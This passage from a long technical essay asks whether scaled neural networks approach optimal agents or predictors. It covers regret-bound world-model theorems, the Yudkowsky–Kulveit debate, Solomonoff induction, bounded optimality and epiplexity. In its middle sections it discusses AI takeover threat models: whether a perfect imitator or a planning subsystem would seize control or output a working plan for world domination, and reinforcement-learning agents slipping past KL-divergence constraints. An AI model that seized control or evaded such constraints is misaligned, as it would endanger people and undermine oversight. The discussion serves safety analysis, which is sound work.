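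In an interview published a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. He thought that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He now expects transformative AI very soon, which makes it more urgent to know what current training methods produce, whether or not the results are near an optimum.

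## The case that near-optimality is enough

If a theorem has a regret bound, scaling only has to bring a network's regret within that bound, not make the network optimal. Several such theorems appeared in 2025 and 2026, all about whether a capable agent must have learned how its environment works. They differ in how much regret they allow and on which tasks.

### World models from bounded regret

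Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, where each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can chain simple goals in order, or allow a choice between several chains. In one example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine step by step or finds an engineer and reports the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy.

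The theorem is that the choices of such an agent, if it never randomises, determine an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with probability p. The agent can press a red button and then push the door 50 times, succeeding if it opens at most k times. Or it can press a blue button first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large, so p can be estimated roughly from the value of k at which it switches. Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101, since each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one.

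The formula tolerates a great deal of failure. For p = 1/2, where the bound is loosest, it gives these figures:

| Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 101 | Depth needed for an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 51 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 57 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 101 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 501 |
| 99% | 0.71 | 5,001 |

An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best policy must still have learned the transition probabilities almost as well as an optimal agent. The depth of the agent's goals matters more than whether it pursues them optimally. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal concerning only the next state while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

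The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is one in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 with a 10 per cent failure rate is 0.0047, nearly five times p. An agent could treat a rare accident as impossible and still meet the condition. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent plans using the information that its choices contain.

Many trained agents randomise, and for them the threshold is stricter. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue wins half the time whatever p is, so its failure rate on these bets is never above 50 per cent, even if it knows nothing about the door. Below one half, an agent's choices give information about p. For p = 1/2 and 50 pushes, Cifuentes's bound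 on the error is about 0.12 at a failure rate of 10 per cent and 0.18 at 40 per cent. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternative chains each, are enough.

### Failures that compound

The generous figures in the table require the failure rate to hold for every goal up to the given depth, which is a demanding condition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep to any such rate as goals get deeper, at least if it never randomises and acts only on its goal and the current state. Suppose such an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best policy to achieve some goal. If it has to achieve that goal 69 times in a row, returning to the start each time, the losses multiply, and it is less than half as likely as the best policy to succeed.

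This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth n in advance. But their bound tightens as n grows and loosens as δ grows, and for a real agent δ is likely to grow with n. If an agent loses 1 per cent at every sub-goal, the bound for p = 1/2 is tightest near depth 100, at about 0.12, and loosens for deeper goals. To bring it down to 0.01, the agent could lose only about one part in 14,000 at each sub-goal. The agent still doesn't have to be perfect, but a tenfold gain in guaranteed accuracy requires a hundredfold cut in the loss per sub-goal.

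Richens and colleagues tested what happens when an agent breaks the condition. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents acted at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from that experience, and used the estimates to plan. The researchers ran ten agents for each amount of experience. They then offered each agent bets at depths from 10 to 600 and reconstructed the probabilities from its choices alone.

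Every agent failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem gave no guarantees, but the reconstruction still worked. With 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, the mean error was 0.171. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. An agent with 10,000 steps has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and sampling error alone would make its estimate of a probability of 0.2 wrong by about 0.03 on average. The reconstruction had therefore probably recovered nearly everything the agent had learned, which would explain why increasing the depth from 100 to 600 barely reduced the error.

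Richens and colleagues conclude that low average regret on deep goals is enough in practice to recover a world model from an agent's choices, even if the agent fails badly on isolated goals. However, all their agents started with an explicit world model, so the experiment does not show whether training would produce one in a network that started without it.

### Average regret

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem for the average case. The agent may randomise, and it faces bets like the one about the door, drawn evenly from all transitions and all values of k. Its average regret, δ̄, is the average proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best policy's. With n attempts per bet, the average error of the reconstructed probabilities is at most

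t/√n + δ̄/c, plus a term of order 1/n.

The constants t and c depend on how clear-cut a bet has to be before the proof counts a wrong choice against the agent. If one side must have at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, t is about 1.73 and c is 2/3. With 1,000 attempts and an average regret of 1 per cent, the two main terms come to about 0.07.

The second term doesn't shrink as n grows. Sufficiently deep goals can make up for almost any shortfall under a worst-case failure rate, but under an average, the error bound is never smaller than the average regret, because c is always below 1.

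Average regret can also be low for an agent that has learned nothing about its world. For example, in a world with 20 states where each action has five equally likely outcomes, an agent could always press red, betting that the outcome it is asked about will seldom happen. It then moves at random until it has made its 50 attempts, and it is not penalised for this because there is no time limit. For any given action, 15 of the 20 conceivable outcomes never happen, so the agent is always right about those. It is wrong about the other five only when k is below 10. Its average regret is about 4 per cent, although reconstructing the transition probabilities from its choices gives zero for every one. In a world with 1,000 states and the same five outcomes per action, its average regret is under 0.1 per cent.

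This example is consistent with Nayebi's theorem, since the average error in the 20-state world is only 0.05, which the bound permits. But a regret of 4 per cent, or of 0.1 per cent, evidently means little unless we know the mix of tests. Nayebi is aware of this problem, which also affects the good regulator theorem. The paper's later theorems require a fair share of clear-cut bets in each direction, so an agent that always gives the same answer does badly.

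The later theorems deal with agents that see only part of their environment. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what such an agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the hidden states. Nayebi considers only whether the agent can predict its observations. Each test fixes a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on whether the resulting observations will be of a certain kind. If half the bets are clear-cut in the sense above and average regret is 2 per cent, the agent chooses the wrong side of the clear-cut bets at most 6 per cent of the time.

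Even a perfect record on such bets shows only which outcomes are more likely than not. To recover the probabilities themselves, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. This method requires much lower regret. Even with lotteries at 100 different odds, the average regret must be below about 0.12 per cent to guarantee a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.05.

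Another theorem concerns memory. Two histories can end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. For example, a door may look the same whether or not somebody locked it earlier. An agent that stores the same thing in both cases must lose on one of them. If such pairs, with clear-cut bets, make up 30 per cent of the evaluation, the agent's average regret is at least 10 per cent. An agent with lower regret must therefore have an internal state that distinguishes at least some of these histories.

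### Failures that an average can hide

Low average regret does not protect against failure in rare situations, because those situations hardly affect the average, just as rare contexts hardly affect a language model's average loss. Some strong game programs, for example, beat almost everyone but lose to opponents who play in one peculiar way. Nayebi states that the conclusions are relative to the tests, and grants that no theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. Evaluators can give more weight to dangerous situations, but only to those they have thought of.

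Lu and colleagues respond by checking the agent's bets about one transition at a time, giving up a guarantee for the whole environment. They certify a transition if the bets about it are consistent with a failure rate below a chosen level, which must be under one half. For certified transitions, their error bound is much tighter than the one from the formula of Richens and colleagues. In a 20-state world with a planning horizon of 100, it was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31.

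They also tested this in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the same agent often got stuck in loops. Its competence in one part of the maze did not predict its competence in another. The main drawback is that certifying a transition requires knowing its true probability, or having a good estimate of it, beforehand. That is feasible in a simulator but much harder in the settings where people most want a guarantee.

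### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

None of these papers tests whether a trained neural network meets the paper's condition. Cifuentes and Nayebi's paper is purely mathematical. Lu and colleagues tested agents that planned with tables of estimated probabilities, as did Richens and colleagues. It is therefore unknown whether any existing network is above the threshold, or how quickly scaling moves networks toward it.

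Some of the necessary tests look practical. Other researchers have already trained agents to pursue new goals stated in the same logical language, and Richens and colleagues suggest applying their reconstruction to those agents. Nayebi thinks the lottery method could be used on the most advanced agents in open-ended settings. One obstacle is the number of bets, which is already about 100,000 in a world with 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per bet. Regret is harder to obtain because it compares an agent with the best possible policy. An experimenter can calculate that policy's success rate in a small artificial world, but nobody knows the best achievable rate for an agent that writes software or negotiates a contract.

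## What a loss-optimal predictor of human text would have to be

The best possible performance is easier to define for a predictor of human text than for an agent in the world, because an optimal predictor's loss would equal the entropy of the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such a predictor would have to be more intelligent than the people whose text it predicts. But Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, argues that a system this good at imitating people would behave like them and so would probably not cause human extinction.

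### Working out who is writing

According to janus, the optimal predictor infers who wrote a passage. While the author is uncertain, the predictor averages the predictions it would make for each candidate, weighted by how likely each is to be the author. Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of a body of text. Where a sentence could begin with either "but" or "however", the first author writes "but" 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. At the first such place in a new document, the optimal predictor gives "but" a probability of 50 per cent, the average of the two rates. If the word turns out to be "but", the first author becomes four times as likely as the second, and the next prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. After a second "but" it is about 76 per cent, and it approaches 80 per cent as evidence for the first author accumulates.

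A predictor that never identified the author would stay at 50 per cent and lose 1 bit at every choice. One given the author's identity from the start would lose 0.72 bits on average, or about 28 bits less over 100 choices. The optimal predictor gets nearly all of this gain, because starting out uncertain between two equally likely authors adds at most 1 bit to its total loss, however long the document is. With a million equally likely authors, it would add at most 20 bits.

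When the same predictor generates text, the early words it samples determine which author the document resembles. Half of its documents have the first author's habits and half have the second's. None blends the two, even though its predictions give weight to both authors.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In the 2023 post on which Christiano was commenting, Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could simply choose the primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Yudkowsky used the example to show that a predictor can need more intelligence than the process that generated the text, though he did not expect a GPT to factor products of large primes.

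His next example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The string is easy to compute from the text, but with a good function, recovering the text from the string is infeasible. Anyone can produce such a list, but predicting the text that follows each hash requires reversing the function.

When a text gives a number before its factors, or a hash before the input that produced it, the earlier text almost determines what follows. Entropy measures only missing information, so it is close to zero here, however hard the continuation is to compute. A predictor whose loss equals the entropy of text must therefore factor every such number and reverse every such hash that people write down.

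Results sections of scientific papers are different, because the methods section often leaves the outcome open. Suppose an experiment might raise or lower some quantity, and experts who read the methods can do no better than even odds. They lose 1 bit on the word that reports the result. A predictor that understands the subject well enough to be right nine times in ten, and assigns 90% probability to each forecast, loses 0.47 bits on average. If nothing in the earlier text could improve that forecast, those 0.47 bits are entropy and no predictor can avoid them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about news stories, which may report events that nobody was clever enough to foresee. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general principle that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes in the world that produced it.

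People make mistakes without understanding them, but a predictor has to anticipate which mistakes a particular writer will make and when. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who accurately plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He also notes that people may spend days on a text, while a network has to predict each token within the fixed number of steps its layers allow.

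His last example is a mind that has read everything a person ever posted online and assigns a probability of 20 per cent to the next nonsense word that person makes up. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with 20 bits for a predictor that assigned equal probability to a million invented words. Yudkowsky grants that GPTs are nowhere near this level. But he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that their task is harder than being a human, and concludes that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Unlike Wentworth's argument, this one doesn't require the predictor to simulate low-level physics.

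### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that human brains are predictors too, and that predicting signals from the senses is as hard as predicting the internet if resources are unlimited. For example, a friend of his who worked on data from the Large Hadron Collider had to model the results of a vast number of particle collisions. In Kulveit's view, people and GPTs differ in their data, architecture and limits on computation, but both have to use limited computation where it reduces prediction error most.

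He therefore thought that the nonsense word was a misleading example. Predicting it would take so much data and computation that he placed any mind capable of it among "weird and incomprehensible Gods", and a clever system with finite resources wouldn't try. He divided errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty procedure as the writer, which makes the predictor more like a human. Predicting random slips would be like predicting lottery numbers. He observed that some people do try to predict those, and that one can't infer much about their minds from the difficulty of the task.

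Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to perform a GPT's task. He said he had not compared that task with every task one might attribute to a brain. He was arguing against the idea that a system that learns to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it.

Kulveit agreed that this argument fails, but still thought it was confused to compare the difficulty of a task with the difficulty of being a human. In his view, one can only ask how well each system does at a stated task. In 2023, neither humans nor GPT-4 could match the other at the other's task. Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it modelled the writing of all humanity at once. Similarly, a person might recommend products to a single Amazon customer better than Amazon's software does, but could not match the software across a hundred million customers.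 He guessed that humanity as a whole would predict text much better than GPT-4 if everyone studied one other person in depth.

By the end, the two agreed that an optimal predictor's intelligence would not be limited to the human level. Yudkowsky's conclusion about how GPTs think also assumes that networks learn the hard parts of the task, but some of those parts have almost no weight in the average loss.

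### What a rare ability is worth

In the list of primes, suppose the factor that comes first could be any of about ten billion primes. A network that can't factor has to guess, which costs it log₂(10,000,000,000), or about 33 bits. A network that can factor loses nothing, and both can find the second factor by division. If such a puzzle occurs once in ten billion tokens, the ability to solve it lowers the average loss by

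33 / 10,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000033 bits per token,

or about 3 billionths of a bit. This is far too little to show up on a loss curve.

Abilities of great practical importance can be almost as hard to detect from average loss. The primes behind many encryption keys have about 300 digits, and guessing one would add about 1,000 bits of loss. A network that could factor such a key would break a widely used form of encryption. But if factoring puzzles were equally rare in the text, this ability would lower the network's average loss by only a ten-millionth of a bit.

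A network's loss can therefore be very close to the entropy of text while the network still lacks abilities that the optimal predictor must have. A gap of 0.01 bits per token could reflect three million missing abilities, each of which would reduce the loss as much as solving the 33-bit puzzle. Training also does little to teach these abilities, since a training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain the puzzle only about 1,500 times, and the answers do not reveal a method for finding them.

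How much an ability reduces loss depends largely on how often it helps. If judging a writer's expertise saves a tenth of a bit on one token in a hundred, it reduces average loss by 0.001 bits per token, about 300,000 times as much as the ability to factor does. This calculation supports Kulveit about codes and nonsense words, but it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's claim where a difficult inference helps predict a great deal of ordinary text.

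### People as next-token predictors

Experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that being human is not enough. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and models predict the same kind of web text. In the first of two games, 60 people guessed each token in random passages before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time, and a model less than a thousandth of its size did better than every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

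Part of this gap may arise because people are unfamiliar with how models divide text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. People also haven't trained for years at this game, as professional players do at Go.

The loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns, so guessing the most likely token is also not quite the task models learn. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second game showed 54 people a prompt with two candidate tokens and asked for the odds between them. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters. From 1,640 answers, the researchers estimated that people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small. This result is less certain than the first, because people are bad at stating exact odds and the players could choose from only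 11 values. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) similarly finds that models assign much finer-grained probabilities than researchers can get by collecting people's guesses.

A newer experiment avoids both tokens and odds. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) had 184 volunteers guess sentences from Ukrainian news articles one character at a time, trying again until they were right. A predictor that knew the order of people's guesses at each character, and how often a first, second or third guess is correct, would have a loss of about 1.20 bits per character. All nine language models did better, with losses from 0.98 down to 0.72, although the articles appeared after their training data ended. The comparison favours the volunteers, because the 1.20 figure excludes the worst 65 per cent of sessions. Including them would raise it to 1.83. But the number of guesses doesn't show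 how confident people were. Lavreniuk and colleagues calculate a lower bound of 0.60, so people who could express their confidence perfectly might conceivably match the models.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes these advantages mostly to memory, so they don't seem to come from the kind of reasoning in Yudkowsky's examples. A model will predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never learned this or have forgotten it. A child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion. Models can also recall a word exactly after reading thousands of others. This kind of memory is close to what Kulveit meant by width.

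GPT-2 could predict text better than people but wrote much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. In an online discussion of their results, one reader suggested counting a model as human-level when judges can't tell its long texts from human ones. Another objected that humans are by definition optimal at producing what humans produce, so no system could surpass them at that task. This limit applies to imitation defined this way, but not to prediction.

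### The perfect imitator

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) relies on this ceiling in its argument about very advanced systems that learn to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then let everyone die. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell from one. A very advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably do neither.

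Evidence on how well models imitate people is mixed. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, tested GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT, and found that they reproduced the variety in people's next-word guesses poorly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models of different sizes with the same training data, and finds that larger ones match such guesses better. But according to Oh and Linzen, models have become worse at explaining reading times since about 2022, because text is more predictable to them than to readers. Scaling may therefore make models better at matching what people write but worse at explaining how long people take to read it.

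Cohen and Hutter also answer two arguments that they trace to Yudkowsky. One starts from the point that a system able to simulate a person making plans must itself be able to plan. They accept this but deny that such a system would carry out plans of its own. To predict people, it needs only the somewhat lazy planning that people do, and a planning routine just returns a list of actions. If it works out which emails would get a computer built, nothing happens until something sends them. In the remark they cite, Yudkowsky makes only the initial point about the ability to plan. The step from there to a takeover is Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction.

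According to the other argument, good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and whatever part of the system makes these choices might pursue its goal of accurate prediction by seizing control of people and resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in that part's experience, its choices would only ever have affected the calculation in progress. The simplest account of that experience is that the choices affect nothing else, so the part would have no reason to try to influence the outside world. This reply is a claim about how a learner generalises from its experience, and it doesn't follow from the imitation being good.

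The two sides can agree about which abilities the optimal predictor has, but they disagree about whether human-like output is enough to establish what a system will do. Cohen and Hutter assume it is, because training selects for that output and any internal process that departed from it would raise the loss. Yudkowsky looks instead at the thinking that produces the output. The actress in his analogy may play a harmless character perfectly, but the audience learns little from her performance about her abilities or what she would do in another role.

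At the exact optimum, the first premise is correct for any prompt that can occur in the training data, because the loss determines every probability for such prompts. A sampled continuation is then as likely as the human text to contain a working plan for world domination. Cohen and Hutter apply this to fiction. They argue that a human story about a superintelligence taking over the world would not include a plan that works, so an accurate continuation would not include one either.

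However, the optimal predictor is indistinguishable from writers who know things that are not on the page, so its abilities exceed those of any human given the same prompt. In Yudkowsky's example, a page begins with the product of two 300-digit primes, and the optimal predictor would continue with the factors. The person who wrote the page could do this because they chose the primes beforehand, but no human who saw only the product could.

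A sympathetic critic objected online that perhaps no human has ever taken over the world only because none was able to, in which case history is little evidence of what a person with much greater abilities would do. The critic still thought that imitators would be safe, but mainly because they would be weak. A defender replied that people usually gain power gradually and tend to want less of it once they have plenty, and that a good imitator would share these habits. This reply would apply to a very capable imitator only if the imitator's motives stayed human in situations that no human has faced.

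Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term. Developers train such agents to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter consider them a serious danger. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading language models are reinforcement-learning agents. Developers try to keep them close to a purely predictive model by penalising the KL divergence between the two. The paper shows that when the predictive model is Bayesian, this penalty does not reliably prevent the agent from doing things that the people it imitates would not do.

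## Whether the limit is ideal or bounded by computation

The optimal predictor of human text can factor 600-digit numbers and reverse hash functions only because its definition puts no limit on computation. Every real network has such a limit. As networks grow, they might be approaching this ideal predictor or the best predictor that can run on a given amount of computation. The two make nearly identical predictions on some data, but on other data the ideal predictor has almost no loss while the bounded one does no better than chance.

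### Solomonoff induction

An exact Bayesian predictor starts with a set of possible sources and gives each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability it assigns to a sequence x is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability of x under source ν and w_ν is that source's weight. The predictor that was unsure which of two authors wrote a document is a mixture of this kind, with two sources. If the data come from a source with weight w, the mixture's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the source in advance, however long the sequence is.

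In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that includes every source a computer program could simulate. The weight of a source is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that this single mixture predicts every computable source well. If the shortest program for a source has 1,000 bits, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits in learning it, or 0.001 bits per token over a million tokens.

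Solomonoff induction is the usual formal version of the ideal predictor. No computer, however powerful, can carry it out, because no algorithm can calculate K in general. Finding the shortest program means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones do. A computer can keep improving its estimates of Solomonoff's probabilities, but it can never determine how far off they still are.

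### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a target that a real machine can reach. They describe an agent by a function that maps everything it has observed so far to its action at that moment. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest expected utility of all possible functions. Usually no program can implement that function, because working out the best action takes longer than the situation allows. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10^50 times longer than the game allows.

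A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program available for its machine:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run.

V is the program's expected utility in the environments E, including any loss from delay. Only finitely many chess programs fit on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules.

This program need not resemble a slightly worse version of the perfect player. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a 4-second deadline, the bounded-optimal program is the 2-second procedure. With an 8-second deadline, it is the 7-second procedure, which may work in an entirely different way. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in ten seconds, the 5-second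 procedure earns more on average than the 7-second one, 0.25 compared with 0.21.

For a language model, the machine is a transformer of a certain size, the program is a setting of its parameters, and utility is low loss. The best transformer with N parameters, which Hoffmann and colleagues used to derive their scaling law, is a bounded optimum in this sense.

### Random bits from a short seed

Computers produce random-looking numbers by stretching a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and a predictor has the generator's code but not the seed. A predictor with unlimited computation can run the generator on all 2^256 seeds and discard those whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. After about 256 bits, it will usually have one seed left, and it can then predict the rest with certainty. Its total loss is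 at most 256 bits, an average of about 0.0003 bits per bit of output.

An efficient predictor can't try 2^256 seeds. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of a cryptographically secure generator from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, so none can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that if the advantage is at most ε, an efficient predictor's expected loss on n bits is more than n − 2 − nε. For an advantage of one in a billion and a string of a million bits, the expected loss is at most about 2 bits below a million. That is almost exactly one bit of loss per bit of the string, although the string's entropy per bit is close to zero.

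Training doesn't help a network break a secure pseudorandom generator. The definition of security that Finzi and colleagues use covers algorithms that come with a reasonable amount of stored advice, however hard that advice was to find, and a network's parameters are advice of this kind. A larger network can break a generator with a 20-bit seed, which has only about a million possible values, but each extra bit doubles the number of seeds to try.

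This assumes that secure generators exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that an OpenAI model recently refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. The new algorithm's running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions. Aaronson also noted that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026, and that AI companies had quietly begun to investigate whether their models could break important cryptographic systems. If one generator were broken, this example could use another, but it would fail if one-way functions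 turned out not to exist.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Ordinary entropy can't express the fact that the million bits look random to every feasible observer. Finzi and colleagues therefore define two quantities that depend on the observer's computing time. Let X be a random dataset, and consider every program P that assigns probabilities to datasets and runs within a time limit T. Choose the program that minimises

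|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is its expected loss on the data. For the chosen program, these are called the data's *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") and *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with time T can usefully extract, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that observer.

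Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program assigns them the right probabilities. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the same two values. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low on both. When the time bound is raised, the sum of the two cannot rise, but epiplexity alone can rise or fall.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks and estimate epiplexity and time-bounded entropy from training. In the simpler method, epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network trains on a billion tokens with an average loss of 3.5 bits per token and a final loss of 3 bits. It has absorbed about 0.5 bits per token, so the epiplexity is about 500 million bits, or 60 megabytes. The time-bounded entropy of another billion tokens is then 3 billion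 bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

This method is partly heuristic. A more rigorous one trains a second network on text sampled from the first and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. It is typically two to ten times slower and gives smaller values, but it ranked datasets similarly in these experiments. Both methods measure what these networks could extract, which may be less than the best possible program could extract.

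The clearest experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. An ideal predictor would have no loss, because the starting row determines the answer. With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the models quickly became optimal. With rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving. With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, they made no progress.

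Even a few steps of rule 30 are hard to undo. With eight steps, the models could predict the final row from the starting row with a loss equal to the entropy, but their loss stayed above the entropy when they predicted the starting row from the final row.

Yudkowsky's list of primes was easier to write than to predict. To study this kind of asymmetry, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row. The best possible loss is h bits, one for each hidden cell. The models reached this loss, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as expected if they were checking every possible value of the hidden cells. If each extra hidden cell doubles the compute needed, a thousandfold increase in compute is enough for only about ten more cells.

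More compute can also change the kind of solution that works best. On rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the rows in between. With little compute, the direct model did better, and it seemed to learn the moving shapes the rule produces and how they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. Wentworth predicts the same kind of change for real data, from useful summaries to the underlying physics. But Finzi and colleagues think simulating physics to predict natural data would probably take more computation than any physical observer could have. They expect that in practice more compute will usually reveal more structure.

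They also compared two ways of writing down chess games. Models that saw the final position before the moves had a higher loss than models that saw the moves first, but also a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles. A model with a lower loss has therefore not always learned more. Among the natural datasets, web text had the highest epiplexity and small photographs had the lowest. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail.

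### What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer's architecture limits its computation more specifically than a time limit does, because the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input increases the parallel work in each layer but not the number of layers.

With realistic numerical precision, one pass through a fixed-depth transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ (surveyed in Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). These are the functions that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can compute when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. Most complexity theorists expect many problems that ordinary computers solve quickly to lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this.

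One such problem is deciding from a list of roads whether you can drive from one town to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses it as an example of what a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do in one pass, since a route may have any number of stages and a fixed number of layers can follow only so many. Adding depth is efficient because each additional round of computation can double the length of the routes covered, so ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 stages. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough for this problem. Widening the layers without adding depth leaves a transformer in TC⁰, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore have different bounded optima.

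Claims about what transformers cannot do are sometimes overstated. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists multi-digit addition among the tasks a transformer cannot do in a single pass, but circuits of fixed depth can add long numbers by computing all the carries in parallel. The results also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a sufficiently deep network may still handle every case that fits in its context.

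Chain of thought can lift this restriction. The transformer writes out its reasoning as intermediate tokens and reads them back, so it has a record of its work and gets another pass for each token. It can imitate an ordinary computer by writing down each step the computer would take and looking back through the record for the last value stored in the location it needs. The added power depends on the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If it can grow as any polynomial in the input length, an idealised type of transformer can solve exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time.

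No polynomial-time algorithm can predict a secure generator's output appreciably better than chance, so even a transformer that reasons at great length would have a loss of one bit per bit of that output. Reasoning brings the bounded optimum much closer to the ideal predictor, but not all the way to it. A model predicting human text also cannot write notes between tokens unless developers arrange for it. Its loss therefore measures what it can do in one pass, which may be much less than it can do when it reasons first.

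### Trained transformers and exact Bayesian answers

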